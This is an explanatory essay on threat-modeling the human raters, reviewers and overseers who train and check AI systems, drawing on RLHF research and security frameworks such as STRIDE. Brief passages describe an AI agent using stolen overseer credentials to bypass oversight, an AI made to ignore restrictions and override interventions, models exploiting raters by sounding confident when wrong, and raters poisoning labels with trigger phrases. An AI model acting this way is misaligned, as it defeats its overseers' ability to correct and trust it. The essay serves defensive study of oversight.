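# Threat-modeling the human overseer in AI oversight

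## Why a human overseer might be treated as untrusted

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems depend on human judgment to shape how those systems behave. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing, which leaves it able to continue almost any text, harmful or helpful. Developers therefore train it further toward answers that people approve of, test whether its answers match what people consider good, and write rules for it to follow. An overseer is any person whose judgment a developer uses to train, check or stop an AI system.

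Security engineers have long asked what happens if one part of a system, such as software, a network, or an employee with keys and passwords, fails or works against its owner. The same question applies to overseers. Some may be careless or dishonest, and others may act under threat or sincerely prefer an answer that only looks good. If the AI learns from all of them alike, its safety depends on people its makers have mostly never met.

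### Where people enter the making of an AI system

Raters, who score, compare, correct or write model outputs, are almost certainly the largest group of overseers. In the classic task, a rater picks the better of two answers to a question, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. Raters also write example answers for a model to imitate, grade conversations that an automated filter has flagged, and draw up rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A member of the public who clicks thumbs up under a chatbot's reply also acts as a rater if the developer uses the click in training, even though the developer hasn't interviewed them or given them a contract.

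Reviewers check the raters' work. A judge decides a question after AI systems have presented answers or arguments, as in experiments where two models debate and a person picks the winner. Rule authors write the guidelines that raters follow and the documents that describe how a model should behave. There are few rule authors, and one sentence they write can affect thousands of labels.

The rater's job has changed a good deal in the past few years. Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of these workers for a feature in The Verge, which Longreads summarizes and 科技迷M (2026) published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. The feature follows Katya, a pseudonymous content marketer who had lost her work to AI. Mercor, a training-data company whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred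 people who wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers later reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training, and managers referred only to "the client".

According to the feature, the change came about because training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. No such test exists for financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies set out to create one, and have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes work good. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each. Bianet's *Humans in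 the machine* (2026) found rates of $150 an hour or more at the top of the market.

A rubric can supply the training reward directly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines the reward for an answer through several weighted criteria. Automatic marking of a math problem is the special case with a single criterion of weight one, which the answer either meets or fails. For a threat model, the important difference is that a preference label records one opinion about one pair of answers, whereas a criterion scores every answer the model tries on that question during training, so an error or bias in its wording recurs each time.

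AI systems now write and apply many of these criteria themselves. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model drafts five candidate rubrics for each pair of answers already labeled with a preference, and a checking step keeps only the rubrics that reproduce that preference. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes earlier work that goes further by having the model under training score its own answers against a rubric. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in a post on their 2025 paper about using AI to strengthen human oversight, describe two ways to combine human and AI rating. Under "rater assistance", a person does the rating with an AI helper that points out flaws. Under "hybridization", people and AI raters work separately, and the developer combines their ratings according to who is likely to be right in each case.

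All this reduces the number of human judgments behind each trained answer but does not eliminate them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* accepts or rejects automatically written rubrics based on their agreement with preference labels, so an error in those labels is now harder to spot.

### How a preference label becomes behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made preference labels central. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) breaks the method into three steps. First, the developer collects human judgments on a sample of the AI system's outputs. Second, the developer trains another model, the reward model, to imitate those judgments by giving higher scores to outputs that people would probably like. Third, the AI system produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the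 system toward outputs that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. No person looks at most of the outputs in this third step.

To get from "A is better than B" to a number, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r(A) for the reward model's score for answer A. Then

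$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(A)-r(B)))}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1/(1+exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would pick A. Fitting runs the other way: the developer has the choices and adjusts the scores until those choices become as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters did pick A, the best-fitting gap is about 1. Suppose ten of those 73 had picked B instead. The split is then 63 to 37, and the gap drops to about 0.53, roughly half. (Real datasets seldom have a hundred labels on one pair. The reward model generalizes across similar pairs, so the labels on those pairs act together in much the same way.)

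The formula doesn't record why 27 people chose B. The reward model receives the same data whether they had different taste, misread the question, clicked at random to finish sooner, or wanted to damage the product.

The usual mathematical framework assumes a more benign overseer. As Casper and colleagues set it out, each label depends on the example, on a human whose desires fit some consistent reward function, and on random noise. This describes careless clicking fairly well, since random errors partly cancel, but it doesn't describe a rater who prefers the harmful answer whenever a certain phrase appears. That rater's errors are systematic, so the reward model can learn them as if they were a preference. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the framework departs from reality in several ways. For example, it leaves out that raters often create the examples themselves, in open-ended conversation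 with the model, which gives a hostile rater control over the question as well as the judgment.

### What "untrusted" means in security

Threat modeling is the practice of working out, before an attack, what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it. The analyst lists the assets, or things worth protecting, which in RLHF include the labels, the reward model and the behavior of the finished AI. The analyst then lists the adversaries who might want to harm those assets and what each can do, and draws the trust boundaries. Data or commands that cross a trust boundary need checking because the two sides have different rights or reliability. An online shop has a trust boundary between the customer's browser and its own server, so the server recalculates the price instead of accepting the total the browser sends, even though nearly all customers are honest.

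The browser in that example is an untrusted component, meaning that the design assumes it may fail or be hostile, so safety does not depend on its good behavior alone. Calling a component untrusted does not imply that anyone has done wrong. "Trusted" is the more alarming term, because in security engineering a trusted component is one that can break the system. A night guard with the only key to a vault is trusted in this sense even if he is unreliable, and so is a rule author whose text goes to every rater without a second reader, whatever the quality of the text. Treating a person as untrusted means adding enough checks that the system survives if that person fails or is hostile. Designers do not add these checks everywhere because they take money and time.

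Much of the vocabulary goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight design principles for shared computers. Two matter most for overseers. Least privilege means giving every user only the access the job requires, which limits the damage from accidents and attacks. In the paper's example, an airline reservation agent can book and cancel seats, but the airline might withhold the power to print a passenger list, so that a police request for one reaches the right level of management. Separation of privilege means that a sensitive action needs two keys in different hands, as with bank deposit boxes and nuclear launches. Security staff now usually call this separation of duties when the keys belong to people. Saltzer and Schroeder write that once the keys are separated, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is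 enough to do the harm.

They also warned that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. Security staff call such a person an insider, meaning someone with rightful access who misuses it, is careless with it, or loses control of it to a thief or a blackmailer. Raters are unusual insiders because submitting labels is what the company asked them to do, so any fault lies in the content of their judgment, which a permission system cannot detect. By contrast, a bank forbids its clerks to alter account balances without instructions, and software can often block them from doing so.

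### People as parts of a system

For a long time, security designers analyzed protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages between machines, and took the user's behavior for granted. Carl Ellison proposed analyzing a wider unit, the ceremony. His abstract, in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007), describes a ceremony as a protocol extended to include human nodes as well as computers, connected by channels such as speech, screens and physical objects. The designer then has to analyze whatever the protocol left out. For example, a browser may check a website's credentials correctly and still fail to protect a user who clicks past the warning.

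In 2008, Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* turned this way of thinking into something close to a checklist. Its list of threats included people who mean no harm but do not understand a security task, are not motivated to do it, or cannot make sound decisions about it. A designer can ask whether a person noticed an instruction, understood it, remembered it, and recognized the situation it applied to, since the instruction might fail at any of these stages. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most users never looked for the padlock icon that marks a secure website. The same questions apply to a rater with a forty-page guideline and a few minutes per task.

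Cranor's framework has two limits here. She designed it mainly for people who mean no harm and left attackers to ordinary threat modeling. Her first recommendation is also to keep humans out of the loop wherever possible, as when antivirus software stopped asking users about each infected file and quarantined it automatically. That works because the software can recognize a virus without the user's opinion, but a developer who wants to know which of two answers people would find acceptable has to ask people at some point.

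In 2023, Casper and colleagues included human threats in their catalog of problems with RLHF. Some raters hold harmful opinions, some make mistakes through haste or boredom, and some poison the data on purpose, for example by rewarding bad behavior whenever a trigger phrase appears. Casper and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how feasible such poisoning would be. They also included honest raters who do not see enough to judge. In one experiment, people judged a robot hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of toward the object. Casper and colleagues class all of these problems as "tractable", meaning that better practice within RLHF could deal with them. They call a problem "fundamental" if no version of RLHF can fully solve it. For example, people judge difficult work poorly even with full information and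 plenty of time, and a model can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate highly, for instance by sounding confident when it is wrong. If this classification is right, familiar security measures should help most against careless or hostile raters, and least when an honest and attentive rater approves an answer that only looks good.

Screening raters creates a further difficulty in RLHF. Screening warehouse or bank staff against a known standard is good practice, but screening raters also determines whose preferences the model will learn. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI described choosing raters partly for their agreement with its researchers' judgments. About half of the raters in that project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old, so the group was already very different from the general public before anyone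 measured agreement.

The underlying point, as Bridgers and colleagues put it, is that humans are "definitionally the source of information about human values". Charlie, a reader of their post, thought they gave this too much weight. He argued that people give different answers in different settings, and that a capable enough AI could predict what a committee would decide, so the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers replied that someone would still have to find out whether the prediction was right, which takes human input. The reply seems correct as far as it goes. Even under Charlie's plan, people supply the evidence and the final test, so there would be fewer overseers to secure, each with more influence.

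An engineer can replace a faulty temperature sensor because the room's temperature does not depend on it. A rater's judgment can sometimes be checked against a fact in the same way, but sometimes it is part of what the AI is supposed to learn. In that case, a rater who disagrees with the majority may have made an error or may hold different values. Security practice offers restricted access, second signatures, background checks and surprise tests, but it is unclear which of these still work when the person under suspicion is also the source of the values.

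## Mapping the people, data flows and trust boundaries

A threat model starts with a map of who sends what to whom and where the trust boundaries lie. The fullest published map of human oversight is in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar et al., 2025), by a team from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Freiburg. The paper treats the whole arrangement, including the people, as a computer application and analyzes it with the procedure an engineer would apply to a banking website.

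They cover AI systems already in use, where a person watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong. They do not cover the raters whose labels train a model. The method still works for raters, but the map looks quite different.

### The map of a running system

Ditz and colleagues' data-flow diagram has six nodes. The oversight personnel are at the center, surrounded by the AI system, its users, a separate IT system that helps the personnel understand what the AI is doing, the personnel's superiors, and an external advisory board. The example is an eye clinic where an AI system reads retinal scans and suggests a diagnosis and treatment. The clinic's doctors are the oversight personnel, the chief physician and business director are the superiors, and outside medical bodies that publish guidelines act as the advisory board.

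Arrows show what passes between the nodes. Scans go into the AI system and results come out. The doctor sees those results, runs them through support software that adds statistics and explanations, and can ask the AI system for more data. In other settings, the overseer might correct the AI system's output or shut it down. Reports go up to the superiors and instructions come down. Patients also talk to the doctor, who gets some evidence this way that does not pass through the AI system.

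Five privilege boundaries, also called trust boundaries, cross these arrows. They separate users from the AI system, users from overseers, the AI system from overseers, overseers from superiors, and overseers from the advisory board. Privilege usually means the right to read data or run software. Ditz and colleagues also include the right to intervene, which puts the overseer above the AI system and the superior above the overseer. By their definition, the advisory board has no privileges inside the system, since its members cannot log in. But the board writes the guidelines on what the doctors should intervene on, so a malicious member could do harm without logging in. An analyst who measures power by access can therefore mistake the board for the weakest party.

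The diagram also shows where an attacker could get in and where information could leak out. The entry points are the users' login, the overseers' login and the superiors' access. The matching exit points are the AI system's output to users, its response to an overseer's login, and the reports that go to superiors. A real site has others. In the clinic, the doctor's computer often stands in the consulting room with its USB ports exposed, and staff sometimes leave patients alone with it.

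### What the map has to protect

Ditz and colleagues list two physical assets, the overseers' login credentials and the users' data. They add seven abstract ones. Three are the standard goals of computer security: confidentiality, integrity (data and functions are correct) and availability (the system works when someone needs it). The other four come from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who asked when a human overseer actually reduces risk. Their answer is that the overseer needs all of the following:

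- Causal power, the ability to do something that makes a difference. A broken stop button does not provide it.
- Epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation to see that a risk is coming and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control, meaning that the overseer can choose an action and carry it out. Lack of sleep can take this away, and so can work so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
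- Fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its high rankings of people of color.

On one account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a responsible one who also has fitting intentions. A racist overseer in an admissions office may meet the first three conditions but lack fitting intentions. Better tools and training would make that overseer more dangerous.

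Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and a measure that supports one can weaken another. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must justify their actions may pay closer attention. But an overseer who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same conditions, concedes that interface designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, although satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

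Listing these conditions as assets widens what counts as an attack. Someone who exhausts, threatens or deceives an overseer has damaged an asset, even if every computer still works.

### STRIDE, letter by letter

After drawing the map, the analyst looks for threats. Ditz and colleagues use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg set out at Microsoft in 1999.

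Spoofing means acting under a false identity. For example, an attacker sends a doctor an email that appears to come from the clinic's IT support, obtains the doctor's password for remote access, and then uses it to act as the overseer in the system. Ditz and colleagues also consider an AI agent that finds an overseer's credentials and uses them to bypass oversight altogether.

Tampering means altering data or a system. A patient could wear contact lenses that look normal to the staff but cause the AI system to misread the scan. The doctor then has to judge the AI's suggestion without knowing that someone has manipulated the scan.

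Microsoft defines repudiation as denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. Ditz and colleagues use the word more loosely, for forbidden operations that poor record-keeping helps to hide. An overseer might take a bribe to approve something prohibited and then edit the log. Course slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, note that a denial can be honest or false, and that the designer should ask what evidence exists. For a preference label, there is very little. A log can show which answer a rater chose and when, but not whether the rater believed it was better.

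Information disclosure means someone reads data they are not authorized to see. The data passing between the AI system, the overseer and the support software reveals how the oversight works. An attacker who learns what triggers an intervention can stop just short of triggering one.

Denial of service means making a system unusable. Ransomware on the clinic's network would disable the software the doctors use to check results. The retinal scanner can run on its own, so it could go on examining patients without effective oversight.

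Elevation of privilege means gaining rights that nobody granted. An attacker may get an AI system to ignore its restrictions and then exploit a software flaw, which gives the system about the same rights as its overseers and lets it override their interventions.

The way the diagram represents people determines how many of these six questions an analyst asks about them. Under a common rule, a process faces all six threats, while an external entity, such as a customer, faces only spoofing and repudiation. The Rose-Hulman slides take this rule from a textbook by the security engineer Adam Shostack. Ditz and colleagues draw the overseers as a process because of their active role, so the analyst has to consider what it would mean to tamper with a person or put one out of service.

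STRIDE fits raters less well. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes tampering as unauthorized data modification, but a rater who submits a false label is authorized to submit it. Microsoft's longer definition refers to malicious modification, which would include a hostile rater but not a careless or sincerely mistaken one. The design review guide also warns that STRIDE can miss important design flaws. Of the assumptions it tells teams to challenge, the most important for raters is probably "that all authenticated users have benign intent".

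### The countermeasures, and what is missing

Ditz and colleagues propose six countermeasures, which they call a minimal set:

- software that detects intruders
- encryption
- network management that filters out floods of traffic
- transparency about the system's components and training data
- training that prepares overseers for phishing, threats and bribes
- red teaming, in which a friendly group attacks the system to find its weaknesses

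Most of these measures protect the computers around the overseer. Only training is aimed directly at the overseer, and it depends on the overseer wanting to do the job properly. Ditz and colleagues mention that a malicious actor might get hired as an overseer, but training in how to resist bribes would do little to stop such a person.

The six countermeasures include neither redundancy, in which several people check the same thing independently, nor separation of duties. This gap is surprising because Saltzer and Schroeder recommended splitting a sensitive action between two keyholders fifty years earlier. Ditz and colleagues come close to separation of duties only in the last paragraph of their final appendix. The clinic's doctors both use the AI system and oversee it, so a doctor who reports one of its errors may also expose their own misdiagnosis. Ditz and colleagues address this conflict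 of interest by calling for a "multi layered" structure that distributes power between different parties, but they do not specify the layers. The same remedy would help wherever a lone overseer could gain by keeping quiet.

Red teaming could reveal the gap if testers included people among their targets. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends treating a human in the loop as a security control whose strength testers must measure. That strength depends on workload, time pressure, the evidence the person can get independently of the AI system, and whether the person can challenge its recommendation.

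### A labeling pipeline, as an illustration

A doctor who misses one of the AI system's errors harms their own patient, while a rater's false label goes into a reward model and may affect answers to people the rater will never meet. The following example of a training map uses invented numbers and does not describe any particular company.

A developer that wants 100,000 preference labels hires one vendor, which recruits 1,000 raters. Each rater compares 100 pairs of answers, and only one rater sees each pair. Twenty reviewers, each responsible for 50 raters, recheck a random 5% of the labels. A guideline author writes the instructions that raters and reviewers follow. A training engineer cleans the labels and trains the reward model. The model under training writes the answers that the raters compare. In the table, a share of the training signal means the share that someone could affect.

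| Who | What they can change | Share of the training signal | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | Their own 100 labels | 0.1% | A reviewer, if the bad labels fall into the 5% sample |
| One reviewer | 250 rechecked labels, and which raters stay on the project | 0.25% directly, 5% through the raters they supervise | Another reviewer, if two ever check the same label |
| Vendor | Who rates, how they are trained and paid, what the developer hears about quality | 100% | The developer, if it has labels from another source |
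| Guideline author | What counts as the better answer | 100% | An outside reader of the guideline, or users after release |
| Training engineer | Which labels to drop and how much weight the rest get | 100% | A colleague who checks the code and the logs |
| The model | Which answers the raters get to compare | 100% | Someone who collects answers from elsewhere |

For a large project, 0.1% per rater is on the high side. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons, each labeled by three to five raters. More than 6,400 raters took part, so the average rater supplied less than 0.02% of the labels. Smaller projects can depend on very few people. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, five of the 56 contractors supplied around half the data.

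Overall shares also don't show how much influence a few raters may have had on one part of a dataset. Only about 170 of NVIDIA's comparisons were in Indonesian, so a few raters could have determined most of what a model learned from that dataset about answering in Indonesian.

Suppose one rater in the invented pipeline labels 90 pairs honestly and gives false answers on the ten that concern a certain company's products. A random 5% check has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing all ten. If the check hits one, the reviewer sees only a disagreement, and honest people disagree often. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At that rate, a reviewer who checks five labels from an honest rater should expect to disagree with one or two.

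Developers can check labelers more closely. OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) generally gave 5% of tasks to ten labelers each and compared their rankings. This should expose a labeler who often disagrees with the others, though not one who misbehaves only on a rare topic. But in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labels entered training as they arrived, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor worker's labels by the time the vendor identified that worker.

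A map can also reveal powers that nobody meant to grant. Wang and colleagues dropped a comparison if even one rater marked both answers as invalid, so any rater could delete any comparison they were shown. In STRIDE's terms, this is closer to denial of service than to tampering. Their other filtering rules gave better protection. Where three people rated a pair, one of them could get it discarded or weaken the recorded preference, but could not reverse a preference that the other two shared.

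The guideline author affects a thousand times as many labels as one rater, although any single instruction will matter only for some of them. If a bad instruction applies to 30% of the pairs, it affects 30,000 labels, and an attacker without access to the guideline would need 300 colluding raters to affect as many. Reviewers make this worse because they use the guideline to decide who is wrong, so a thoughtful rater who departs from a bad instruction will appear to be at fault.

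This can happen without any ill will. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers, and OpenAI's researchers suspected this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. In the 2019 project, researchers told labelers to penalize inaccurate or repetitive summaries but said nothing about copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. One explanation was the missing instruction, and another was that labelers could work quickly if they mainly checked for copying. Either way, labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, so their ratings did not reveal the problem.

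A vendor's influence is hard to see when there is only one vendor, but NVIDIA used two. Scale AI's raters handled about 80% of the comparisons and tended to express firm preferences, while Translated's raters, who handled the multilingual comparisons, more often expressed hedged ones. Wang and colleagues suspected that Scale AI might train its raters, openly or not, to express stronger preferences. They added that the multilingual questions may just have been easier, so the answers differed less.

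The model limits what raters can express even when it has no aim of its own. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday requests. When someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would prefer a reply that draws on religious faith and others a secular one. When a model produced four candidate answers in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. A rater who wanted such an answer usually could not choose it, and the label would record a preference between secular answers. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

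Engineers usually place checks where data moves from a party with fewer rights to one with more. In this pipeline, they would check the labels coming in from raters. The developer's guidelines and the model's answers move the other way, to the raters. Without a map, a developer could easily leave both unchecked while putting a lot of effort into checking labels, the flow where each person has the least influence.

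### Five kinds of adversary

In threat modeling, an adversary can be anyone whose behavior the design has to withstand, including people who mean no harm. Careless overseers, whose errors are often random, are the mildest kind. Sterz and colleagues describe how people can stop checking a reliable system after a long run without trouble, which psychologists call "learned carelessness".

Self-interested overseers have goals other than giving the right answer, such as earning the same pay for less work, and often don't care which label an item gets. Wang and colleagues banned their raters from using AI tools, and both vendors took steps to enforce the ban, presumably because the temptation was obvious. The doctor who stays silent about an AI error to hide a misdiagnosis is also self-interested.

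A hostile overseer cares which label an item gets because they want the model to behave badly in some particular way. They may work honestly on everything else to avoid attention.

When an overseer is compromised or coerced, the label is recorded under the overseer's name, but someone else chose it after stealing the account or threatening its owner. Ditz and colleagues treat both cases as a loss of self-control, and bribery as a loss of fitting intentions. For the defender, though, a bribed rater resembles a hostile one, because whoever pays the bribe chooses which labels to falsify.

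Finally, the model may mislead even an honest and attentive overseer. This person lacks epistemic access because the model they are judging controls much of what they see.

A rater whose values simply differ from the guideline author's belongs to none of these groups, though their labels can look exactly like a hostile rater's.

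## Deciding what counts as a failure when people are the source of values

A threat is something that could break a requirement, so threat modeling starts with requirements. One requirement for a bank is that account balances change only when a customer or an authorized clerk orders it. The obvious requirement for human raters, that their labels be correct, applies to only part of what they do.

### Two kinds of judgment

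A judgment is checkable if the developer can compare it with a fact or a written rule fixed in advance. For example, the developer can check whether a court case cited by the AI is real, or whether an answer includes a warning required by the guidelines. A rater who approves an invented case has made an error, whether because of tiredness, a bribe or an honest slip. The cause matters for deciding what to do about the rater, but the developer can establish the failure without knowing the cause.

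Value judgments concern what is good or acceptable, and they have no independent answer key. When someone asks an AI system whether their late father was a good man, one reply may be franker and another kinder. A rater's choice between them is evidence about which is better. Requiring labels to match the right answer doesn't help the developer identify bad labels, because the labels are the developer's best information about what the right answer is.

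Written rules are less checkable than they look, because a rule is checkable only as far as different people who read it reach the same verdict. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five annotators applied the same rubric to the same 30 outputs. When judging whether outputs had kept to their scope, one annotator marked 1 as below target and another marked 13. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

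Some technical work avoids the problem by assuming that every answer has one true preference score. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) defines noise as any departure from that score, and trains a reward model that can leave out labels at odds with the consensus on similar examples. The paper uses an automatic error finder to estimate the share of noisy labels in public datasets, which ranged from 1.4% to 47.8%. A dataset with nearly half its labels wrong would be almost useless for factual questions, but if the labels record tastes, the error finder may mostly be flagging people whose tastes are hard to predict.

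### Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

A developer might hope to watch a rater for long enough to work out what the rater wants and where they slip. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this fails. They describe a person with three objects. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p is everything that turns wants into actions, including knowledge, habits, biases and blunders. The policy π is what the person would do in every situation. The three fit together as

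$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only π and wants to recover R. But any R at all is compatible with any π, since the planner might ignore R and produce π regardless. There is also a mirror image of every explanation. Let −p be the planner that does with any goal what p would do with the opposite goal. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A person who pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and chooses wrongly every time. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the person's policy, π, perfectly from the start, so watching for longer would not help.

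When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation. The mirror image is only two minus signs longer than the original. Some absurd explanations are shorter than either, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, or that the person wants exactly what they do. A believable account of a person has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

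The result has two weaknesses. Which program is shortest depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue only informally that believable explanations are longer than absurd ones. Even so, simplicity isn't a good guide, because in any ordinary language the mirror image is about as simple as the true explanation.

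Suppose a rater picks the more cautious answer every time. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What the rater wants | How that produces the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Values caution | Answers that avoid harm | Picks the answer they think is better |
| Misread the guideline | To follow the guideline | Believes it always demands the safer answer |
| Took a bribe | Money | Picks what the payer asked for |
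| Mirror image | Reckless answers | Always picks the one they like less |

The labels do not rule out the fourth, though nobody would take it seriously. The developer rules it out using a belief about people held before seeing any labels. Comparing the rater's choices with and without the bribe would not settle the matter either. A difference would show that the payment affected the choices, but not whether it corrupted a good judge or induced a lazy one to start reading, as ordinary wages are supposed to do.

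Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting as if he holds that pair. She calls. She might want to win his money and believe he is unlikely to have the pair, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win a big pot and believe his betting shows that he has it. These goals are opposites, but either could explain her call. Observing how Alice reached the decision could distinguish them, provided the observer could tell which part of her thinking was about the cards and which was about Bob.

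### What other evidence can add

People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what behavior is reasonable, and that people could not have learned these from observation alone. They say the result is "no reason for despair", since a few such assumptions plus enough data might suffice to infer people's goals.

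Three modest assumptions help determine when a rater's choice counts as a failure. The first is that people seldom aim for the opposite of what they choose, which lets the developer set aside the possibility that a rater's values are the reverse of what their choices suggest. The second is that people who understand a question better usually give answers closer to their own values, so the developer can test for misreading by explaining the guideline again and seeing whether the choices change. The third is that a stranger's payment for a particular answer is no reason to think that answer better. This assumption doesn't help detect a bribe, but it lets the developer count the bribe's influence on the answer as a failure once someone finds it.

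Asking raters for reasons helps in the same way. A rater who writes "the guideline says to refuse medical questions" reveals a misreading that might not be clear from a hundred labels. But a bribed rater can invent a reason, and in experiments on choice blindness, honest people have defended choices they never made.

Reflection, in which a rater thinks again with more time or more arguments, should remove some slips, but it also lets whoever supplies the arguments influence the rater's answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on a well-known puzzle about gambles. People disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side. Changing the order of questions can also alter how people describe their own values. So when a developer asks a rater to reflect, the answer will depend partly on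 how the developer asks.

Consistency over time is the easiest of these to measure, and recent results vary a lot. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when their first preference had been strong, and 59% when it had been slight. The answers were to questions they had asked in the past, so no one else knew better what they wanted. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within a point of the original. Different people agreed only weakly with one another, though, which suggests stable differences in how they judged.

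Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two existing datasets. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the AI offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help in defeating a reactor's safety controls and zero to a reworded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types. The rater may have no opinion and answer only because an answer is required, form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, misunderstand the task, or have a real preference. Of 44 cases they classified in one dataset, in which a rater had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, they attributed 25 to having no opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to misunderstanding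 and one to a real but unsettled preference. They picked these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions do not describe ratings in general.

Dropping the raters who contradict themselves most would move the line between acceptable and harmful, even though it appears to be a neutral quality check. When Ghafouri and colleagues tried this, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive. But someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room for self-contradiction, so the filter may partly select severe raters.

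Consistency also doesn't show whether a cautious rater's judgments reflect their values. Someone who values caution will be consistent, but so will someone who always misreads the guideline in the same way, and a rater paid to follow a simple instruction may be more consistent than either.

### How much disagreement is error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same AI answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one had more than a slight preference, in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Answer length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44%. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%, and ambiguous requests for 20% and 22%. Errors appeared in 14% and 24%.

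*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) takes this work to show that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements, but the figures do not quite support that. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the AI's answers, which some raters may have missed and others noticed but forgiven, and does not count careless raters. The researchers also inferred causes from the answers, so they could easily have recorded a random click on two answers of different length as a disagreement about length. The safer conclusion is that most disagreements have a plausible explanation other than annotation error, so a developer shouldn't treat disagreement as proof that raters did bad work.

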